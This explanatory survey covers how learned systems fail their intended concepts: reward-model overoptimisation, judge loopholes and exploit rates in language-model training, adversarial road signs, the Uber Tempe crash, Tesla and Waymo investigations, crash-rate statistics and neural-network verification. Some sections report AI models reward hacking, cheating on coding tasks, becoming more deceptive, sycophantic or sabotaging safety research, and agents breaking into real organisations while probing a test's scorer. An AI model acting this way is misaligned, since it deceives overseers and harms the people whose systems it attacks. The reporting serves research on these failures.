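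Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before the first pass through the training data is complete.

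How far developers can go depends on how many comparisons the proxy has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a ceiling for a simple model in which the true scores of answers are independent draws from a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the upper bound.

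They then repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) goes from 2.5 to 3.6, and another improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in ln M fits almost as well, and on that line 150 million would be enough. On either fit, making a proxy safe to optimise by collecting more of the same data soon becomes very expensive.

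Using a bigger reward model does not reliably solve the problem either, although Gao and colleagues saw smooth improvement with size within one family. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the model. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 67.5 to 84.1 per cent. One model chose the good answer only 21 per cent of the time on one kind of exploit, and a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories.

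### Which errors training finds

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. In mathematics training, for example, a language model often judges whether an answer matches the correct one, and some judges accept a lone "{" as correct. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked which of a judge's flaws training will exploit first. They multiplied how often a model produces a pattern before training by how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. If 2 per cent of the 256 answers in a training step consist of the pattern, and the judge accepts it 61 per cent of the time, the model receives about three undeserved rewards per step.

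Of the team's 36 main training runs, 12 led to exploitation. The pattern with the highest product came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in a group of eight answers, so the training method gives it more weight.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns because their small model hardly ever produced them unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers). Without planting, 300 training steps led to no exploitation. A serious flaw in a judge can therefore stay harmless until the model produces an answer that exploits it. For a self-driving car, engineers would need both a list of the scenes in which the detector misses a red lamp and an estimate of how often the planner will try routes that contain them.

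*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test environment for AI agents, reports an exploit that nobody had planted. During reinforcement learning, the agent began filling its outputs with increasingly complex code, which caused the judge to accept them by mistake. Adding a check on style stopped this.

Commercial models differ widely in how often they use exploits. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where models use software tools, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares R1-Zero's rate with 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. This suggests that the additional training encouraged exploits, but the comparison covers only one family of models on one set of tasks, and the survey advises against pooling such rates. In *EvilGenie* (2025),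 a set of programming problems, all three commercial coding agents cheated, far more often when the problem was ambiguous. Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones, though the study could not rule out that cheating had merely moved to harder tasks.

Learning to exploit one measure can also change behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model trained on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and then on some of the company's real training tasks. It learned to cheat on those tasks and also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but milder effect. A model that learned to game coding tasks became more sycophantic, though its training did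 not directly reward sycophancy.

### Attackers and road signs

An attacker deliberately searches for a system's errors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently mislead one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Other laboratory studies reported high success rates, mostly against academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether those results hold for cars on the market. It reproduced three published attacks meant to make a sign undetectable and tried them on four recent car models, using stop signs and speed-limit signs.

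The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent against models other than the one used to design the attack. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack had no effect, and the other two worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. Both were against the stop-sign function of the same car.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars memorised signs. Once they had detected a sign, they kept it in memory until they passed its position, even if the team had hidden it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. Suppose there are 20 such moments, all independent, and the attack works 90 per cent of the time at each. The sign then stays hidden on only 12 per cent of approaches (0.9²⁰). The same memory helps anyone who puts up a fake sign, since the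 car has to detect it only once. A fake that works just 10 per cent of the time at each moment is detected on 88 per cent of approaches.

But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one function that failed memorised stop signs and the only car without a memory withstood every attack. The manufacturers' networks may differ more from academic ones than academic ones differ from each other.

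The 6.67 per cent success rate applies to attackers who pick a car and a method at random. An attacker who knows which combination works will use it, and the success rate for that car was 100 per cent. The team also drove at only 5 miles per hour, on sunny afternoons, and tested functions that display a sign to the driver, so the results do not give a failure rate for cars that drive themselves.

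*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reports that researchers have paid much less attention to attacks on traffic-light recognition. The tests it reviews mostly used open-source driving software or academic networks. One optical attack on an academic network succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time at low speed. A map of signal positions, like Fairfield and Urmson's, would help a car detect a missing lamp but not a wrong colour.

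### Protecting a fixed concept

In most of the reward experiments above, the proxy stayed the same while the model learned to exploit it. The most direct remedy is to stop training early. In Yang and colleagues' run on scientific questions, stopping at the peak would have kept a score of 67.5 per cent, about 21 points above the model's final score. Developers can find the peak only if they have a better measure than the proxy. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so the team used it only at intervals.

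Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model did no better than early stopping. The gold score at a given distance from the original model was the same with and without the penalty, which only made training settle at a shorter distance. They add that this result may depend on the training settings.

Ensembles, in which several proxies score each answer, can do more to limit over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found no decline in true quality under best-of-n when the scores were combined pessimistically, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. A plain average still allowed over-optimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic scores reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. *Scalable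 Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar protection from a single network with three outputs, which takes much less compute than three networks.

An ensemble cannot correct errors that all its members share. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of three image networks, the search still found images that scored at least 90 per cent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

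Yang and colleagues kept the judge and the criteria but ignored a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. Ignoring about half of them raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on scientific questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical ones. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more.

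### Retraining the concept

Developers can also change the concept by adding the inputs that fooled it to its training data. Nguyen and colleagues tried this, labelling the fooling images as an extra class. For the photograph network, the median confidence that a new search could reach fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. For the digit network, a new search after each of 15 rounds of retraining still found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

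Even the successful retraining may give only narrow protection, because the photograph network had apparently learned the style of the fooling images, which would not help against a search that draws in another style. When the team showed it 70 images that people had made with the same kind of formula and could recognise, it classed 45 of them as fooling images. Retraining hardly changed the networks' error rates on ordinary images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed how much harder the photograph network had become to fool.

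*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate answers that exploit a reward model, then adds them to that model's training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit and produced better language models. In a similar experiment, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that language models trained with such reward models drifted less from their starting point and that a judge model preferred their answers more often. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase this preference further.

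The reward model can also learn from fresh ratings while the language model trains. If that happens in k rounds over a total distance d, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by

b × d × ln k

compared with a single round, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining and did find that over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round while the gains in performance diminished. It also mattered where each round began. Starting again from the original model was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go, and the alternatives often failed to recover from damage in an early round.

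## Records of deployed systems: crash investigations, recalls and mileage

Manufacturers rarely publish the logs researchers need to compare a car's internal variables with what was in the scene of a crash on a public road. One of the fullest public records of the categories a self-driving system used before a crash comes from Tempe, Arizona, where one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road after dark.

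### The Uber crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

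| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Along the left lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
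| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away. The system tracked her until the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

The system used the labels to predict where objects would go. It combined a typical goal for each kind of object with the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its history and treated it as new. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the system assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

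Herzberg was walking across the road, but the system discarded its record of her movement each time it relabeled her. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, a label had lasted long enough to build up some history, but the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist normally would.

The correct label might not have been enough, because the system was designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a marked crossing. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next.

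A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have left plenty of time to stop the car. It was then about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact and travelling at just under 45 miles per hour. Steady braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it within that distance, and the system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had recognised the danger, but it did not brake immediately. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took control. It did not alert the operator when this second began. After that second, it would brake hard only if braking within its limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe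 the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The pause probably mattered less than it seems, because most of the opportunity to avoid the crash had passed while the labels were changing. The system also let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If braking had started immediately and increased at that rate, the car would still have been travelling at roughly 35 miles per hour when it reached her. (This figure and the 2.7 above are calculated here from the logged speeds.)

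The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

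The other safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

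The crash shows a category failing, since a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian and the system didn't classify her as one. The investigators noted that developers of such systems rely on machine learning, but they didn't explain how this classifier arrived at its labels, so it is unclear, for example, whether its training data contained too few people pushing bicycles. The rules about goals, history and braking are much easier to judge because people could state them and then change them.

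After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, allow for pedestrians who cross away from crossings, and stop holding back emergency braking. Uber then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018. The system labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, early enough to prevent the collision. The simulation combined better labels with better rules, so it does not show how much each contributed.

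Several press accounts misidentified the fault. Smart Cities Dive listed "pedestrian" among the labels that the system alternated between, but the NTSB's timeline lists "bicycle" instead. It also said that the car failed to stop because nobody had programmed the system to react to jaywalkers. Fortune (2019) accurately quoted the NTSB's statement that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, and the same passage of the NTSB report gives the missing crossing as a reason the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. But the report's more detailed sections describe crossings as affecting the goals that the system assigned to pedestrians after it had labelled them, so a rule about jaywalking could not have helped while the label was "vehicle" or "other".

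The self-driving Uber's braking system was designed to avoid an imminent collision after the one-second delay, if braking within the limits would be enough. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) incorrectly reported that the system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

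### Tesla's driver assistance at red lights

No comparable timeline is public for the cases closest to the rule "if red light, stop". In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise at all times. The cars had reportedly run red lights and moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the case, covers about 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

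In six of the crashes, a car with the system engaged entered a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles. Four of the six injured people. There were also 18 complaints and one media report of cars that did not stop fully, did not stay stopped, or did not detect and display the signal's colour correctly.

Several different faults could explain these reports. If the screen shows green while the lamp is red, the "red light" variable is probably wrong. If it shows red and the car drives on, the fault is more likely in planning, although the screen and the planner might not use the same variable. At least some of the cars stopped completely before driving into the junction. They may have identified the red light and then responded to a green light meant for another lane, or the planner may have started the car too early for some other reason.

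NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable because several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. An unusual arrangement of signals could mislead a learned detector there every time, but an error in the map could also cause repeated incidents. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action at this junction. If Tesla fixed only this junction, the same fault could still exist at others with a similar layout.

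NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla in December when there were 80 complaints and reports, requested a timeline for each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla was to include how the system classified each signal, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with map data and what the system planned to do. The letter also asked how the system handles conflicts between the map and its sensors, and between what it displays and what it plans. Complete answers would show which step, from detecting the signal to braking, had failed, at least in the crashes.

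Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. In early March, because of the volume of data, NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 13 April to describe its changes to the software. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records another partial extension on 20 March. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding on the cause since then.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into whether Full Self-Driving can detect poor visibility, a likely source of distribution shift, and respond appropriately. The agency has since advanced the case to an engineering analysis, with nine crashes on record, one of them fatal. If glare or fog hides an object, the system may have no usable information about it, even if the learned category works well on clear images. Safety then depends on whether the system can tell that its view is poor.

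News reports from 2026 describe more fatal crashes but give little information about their causes. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, that killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies further cases from federal records and notes that those records are heavily redacted. A record that the system was engaged doesn't show whether it missed the stop sign, detected the sign and drove on, or had just handed control to the driver.

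NHTSA opened a review of a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis, which have no human driver, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2026), dated 9 October, lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles and no crashes or injuries. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) described the evidence as three videos and four incidents in the agency's database, but the agency's table lists four incidents in total, three of which come from social media reports included in the petition.

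"Active school zone" is a harder category than "speed limit 20", because it can depend on the time of day, the school calendar or a flashing lamp. A car that speeds there may have missed the sign or used an outdated map. Or it may have classified the zone correctly and followed a planner that allows some speeding. The petition is only an allegation so far, and NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to accept it.

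### Waymo: dark signals, school buses and a pole

If a detector reports only "red" or "not red", a traffic light without power counts as "not red", and a car that follows the rule "if red light, stop" may drive through without stopping. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic.

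Waymo said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first, and the power cut led to so many requests at once that the replies came late. If this is right, the cars had a suitable category and rule, and the delay came from remote assistance. Such checks are useful because a dead signal and a lit one that the camera has missed can look alike to the software, even with a map that marks where the signal should be. But a check that works for a few doubtful signals can fail when thousands become doubtful for the same reason.

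In the school-bus case, the cars were not cautious enough. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times. According to Infobae, the company responded in December with a voluntary software recall, and the NTSB later opened an investigation. A recall of self-driving cars is often a software update that doesn't require taking the cars to a garage.

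To follow the school bus rule, a car has to identify the bus, recognize from its flashing lights and extended stop arm that it has stopped for children, determine whether the law applies to the car's own side of the road, and stay stopped until the signals end. An error at any of these steps can produce the same illegal pass, so the number of passes does not show whether a learned concept was at fault. A recall shows that the manufacturer thought a software change was necessary, but that change could be to a detector, a planner or a written rule.

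Waymo gave a more specific explanation for its utility-pole recall of June 2024. The previous month, an empty car had hit a wooden pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley, and the company recalled all 672 of its cars. It said that the software had assigned the pole a low damage score and that its map did not include the alley's hard road edge. A damage score estimates how harmful it would be to hit something, so the software had presumably detected an object there but treated it as nearly harmless. Waymo corrected the score and updated the map. Its explanation left unclear whether the score had been learned in training or set by an engineer.

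An earlier recall resembles the Tempe crash more closely. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Both cars had detected the pickup, but Waymo said its software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the direction it faced did not match its direction of travel. As in the Tempe crash, the prediction depended on what such an object normally does.

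### AI agents that attacked real organisations

In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. The agents may have mistaken real systems for practice targets, but the published explanations do not establish this. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations by its models during misconfigured evaluations. Misconfiguration could well lead a model to treat real machines as part of the exercise, but it is primarily a fault in the test environment. A category mistake fits less well as an explanation for the case of OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated that case and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. An agent could attack the platform for that purpose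 even if it recognised the platform as real.

### How many miles without a death?

Counting failures avoids the question of what a system's concepts mean. If a car drives far enough and rarely causes harm, people can have some confidence in it without knowing whether its "red light" variable also activates for pedestrians. However, it takes many miles of driving to justify that confidence.

Suppose that each of n trials fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures at all is

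(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

To rule out a failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be 5 per cent or less. It equals 5 per cent when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore

p ≤ 3/n.

By this rule, the 3,000 red lights without a miss showed that a detector's miss rate was below one in a thousand.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

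3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

A safe fleet can easily fail this test by bad luck. The table gives the chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, depending on how dangerous the cars really are.

| Death rate compared with human drivers | Chance of no deaths |
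|---|---|
| Double | 0.25% |
| Equal | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| One tenth | 74% |

If one person dies, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only show that it is below a limit, a fleet would need to drive until about 96 people had died, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the death rate of human drivers, that is 8.8 billion miles.

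A clean record over a shorter distance can prove little. Uber's test cars in Tempe had driven the 11.2-mile route on which the fatal crash happened about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Even if none of those trips had involved a death, the upper bound on the death rate under the 3/n rule would have been one every 187,000 miles, almost 500 times the national rate. Human operators could also take over, so the trips did not test the software alone.

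The fleet's earlier incidents gave little warning either. The NTSB counted 37 between September 2016 and the crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two. In one it struck a bent bollard, and in the other it struck a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. Operators sometimes encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it, so the company knew about this hazard even though it didn't appear in the crash record.

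### Waymo's crash rates

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates after far fewer miles. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo later reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

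Differences this large are hard to explain by chance. The main criticisms concern the comparison with human drivers and how far it extends. Waymo's own staff did the analysis and had to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. They raised the human rate for all injury crashes on the assumption that about 32 per cent go unreported. Without this adjustment, an 80 per cent reduction would shrink to about 71 per cent, which would still be a big improvement.

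Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, has repeatedly argued that the mileage so far is too low to establish a fatality rate, and the calculation supports him. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers would average only 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles and would have a 25 per cent chance of having none. The count also depends on which deaths are included. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. That death belongs in a count of crashes involving Waymo's cars, but it is little evidence of how safely they drive.

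The 3/n rule also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet that shares software. The two Waymo cars that hit the towed pickup made the same error within minutes, and the power cut affected many cars at once. Like any test sample, a record from Phoenix and San Francisco covers only the roads and conditions the cars encountered.

There is no public figure for Tesla's red-light violations per mile driven with the system engaged. Eighty complaints and reports could mean a serious defect or a rare one, depending on that mileage, so NHTSA asked Tesla for it month by month. The number of violations is also uncertain, because many drivers who brake in time will never file a complaint.

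Software updates also make mileage harder to use as evidence. A fleet driving two million miles a week would take more than two and a half years to cover 275 million miles, and its developers would probably change the software many times in that period. Miles driven with an older version are still useful evidence if the changes were small, but someone has to show that they were, using evidence other than the mileage.

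Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that causes no harm. For example, a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing does not add to the crash rate.

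## Formal verification: what has been proved about learned systems

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, including rare ones that a fleet has never met on the road but that an attacker or a planner would find by searching. But it needs an exact statement of what the network must do, and nobody can define a red light in terms of pixels. Researchers have therefore proved other properties: that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly, that it agrees with another network's answer, that a training task leaves only one possible meaning for each concept, or that a vehicle stays safe as long as its perception errors stay below a limit.

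### Small changes to the input

Consider a toy detector that reads the red value r and the green value g of a single spot in the image, each between 0 and 1. Its score is

ReLU(r − g) − ReLU(g − r)

and it reports "red" if the score is positive. ReLU is the fixed function that many networks apply in each unit. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With r = 0.8 and g = 0.3, the score is 0.5.

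If noise can change each input value by up to 0.1, there are too many combinations to test. Interval bounds, the simplest verification method, cover all of them by calculating the lowest and highest possible value at each step.

| Quantity | Changes of up to 0.1 | Changes of up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 |
| g | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| ReLU(r − g) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
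| ReLU(g − r) | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Score | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 1 |

With changes of up to 0.1, the score is at least 0.3, so the detector always reports "red". This is a robustness certificate. With changes of up to 0.3, the lower bound is −0.1, so there is no certificate. The input r = 0.5, g = 0.6 is a real counterexample because its score is −0.1.

A negative bound can also be a false alarm. The score ReLU(r) − ReLU(r − 0.2) equals 0.2 for every r between 0.6 and 1, but interval bounds give a range from −0.2 to 0.6. The lower bound comes from subtracting the highest value of the second term from the lowest value of the first, although both terms depend on the same r. Better tools carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. Here the formulas are r and r − 0.2, and their difference is 0.2. If a unit could be either positive or zero, no single formula fits it, so the tool approximates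 it or splits the problem into two cases. With n such units there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, although a good tool can often rule out large groups at once.

The proof concerns only the numbers r and g, so a red shop sign with r = 0.8 and g = 0.3 gets the same certificate as a red lamp, even though calling the sign a red light is wrong. The counterexample has a similar weakness. A spot with more green than red may not be a red light, so the detector may fail to get a certificate because it correctly changed its answer.

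Within its limits, though, a certificate is stronger than any test. No search can find a change of 0.1 or less that fools the detector at that spot. The altered road signs in the attack experiments are outside those limits, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

### How far robustness proofs reach

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for programs that prove or disprove properties of neural networks. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

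Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, carries formulas through the network and splits cases as described above. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks and property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance: ten safety properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
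| Photo classifier with 138 million parameters: same answer after pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector: object still found after pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor-object classifiers: same answer after a camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers: same answer after pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks come closest to having a specification in the full sense. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft and their outputs are turn advisories, so a property of the network is also a claim about aircraft if the measurements are right. Each network has only 300 units. When researchers first verified them, checking a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each property, and three tools settled all 186.

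The photo classifier shows how large a network the tools can handle, although each of its 18 proofs covers changes to only one photograph. Some allow a single pixel to change, and others allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values. For the indoor objects, the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is less than a car's camera moves when the engine starts.

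The contest's verification tools did worst on traffic signs. The three networks classified between 82 and 96 per cent of German test signs correctly. The tools had to determine whether the networks' answers were stable for nine images, each at five sizes of pixel change, and no tool proved stability in any case. These networks restrict most of their internal numbers to +1 or −1 to save computing power, so the result may not apply to ordinary sign detectors.

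Benchmark designers often leave out the easy cases, so these counts do not give the share of images on which a network is stable. A better measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specially for such proofs. One classified 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. Raising the tolerance to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, reduced these figures to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent for a network of the same design. Across six such networks, the tool reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on 5 per cent of the images, so the share on which the networks are both correct and stable may be slightly higher than the certified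 figures.

Certified accuracy involves meaning, because a person labelled each test image. The certificate extends that label to images that look almost identical, but not to a photograph of the same junction at dusk or to one that nobody has labelled.

Verification tools have bugs too. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers scored as wrong or that lacked the required counterexample. An unfinished prototype had 955 such answers, the tool in fourth place had 94, and the winner had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers do not check the proofs, so an answer of "proved" stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 problems with vision transformers, for example, one tool reported 200 proofs and the overall winner 123. The designers had filtered out most of the images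 with counterexamples, and they warn that this version of the benchmark may not expose mistakes in the tools. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that an independent program can check.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds numbers at every step, and the rounding depends on the hardware and software. A proof may therefore not hold for the network as it runs. An answer very close to the decision boundary, for example, can change on another machine.

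### Properties that refer to another network

Xuan Xie, Kristian Kersting and Daniel Neider proposed a way to write "if red light, stop" as a formal specification in 2022. In their method, neuro-symbolic verification, a second network h supplies the category. The property of the driving network f is then

for every image x: if h(x) = "red light", then f(x) = "brake".

A verification tool can work on this property because h and f are both formulas. If the property holds, f can miss a red light only where h misses it too, so f's miss rate is at most h's. Engineers could thoroughly test a large, slow and accurate h, then prove that the small, fast f in the car brakes whenever h would detect a red light. Their evidence about real lamps would still come only from testing h.

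An error in h can also make the proof worthless. If h never reports a pedestrian, as in the ambulance example, every driving network passes. Bortolotti and colleagues list this kind of verification among the tasks that low-quality concepts undermine.

Another problem is that "every image" includes patterns of static that h mistakes for a red light, like those that fooled the digit network. Since f will probably not brake for all of them, the tool would report counterexamples that no camera will ever record. Researchers can avoid this by adding a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image, and proving the property only for images it can produce.

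In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator tilts handwritten digits by varying amounts, and verification tools try to prove that a classifier still classifies each digit correctly. Six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. Tilting is a more natural change than adding independent noise to every pixel, but a proof covers only the tilted digits that the generator can produce.

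Generators also make mistakes. In another benchmark, a generator draws an image for a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the given distance. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Either network could be at fault in those 12, and a generator's errors would carry over into any proof that uses it in place of a camera.

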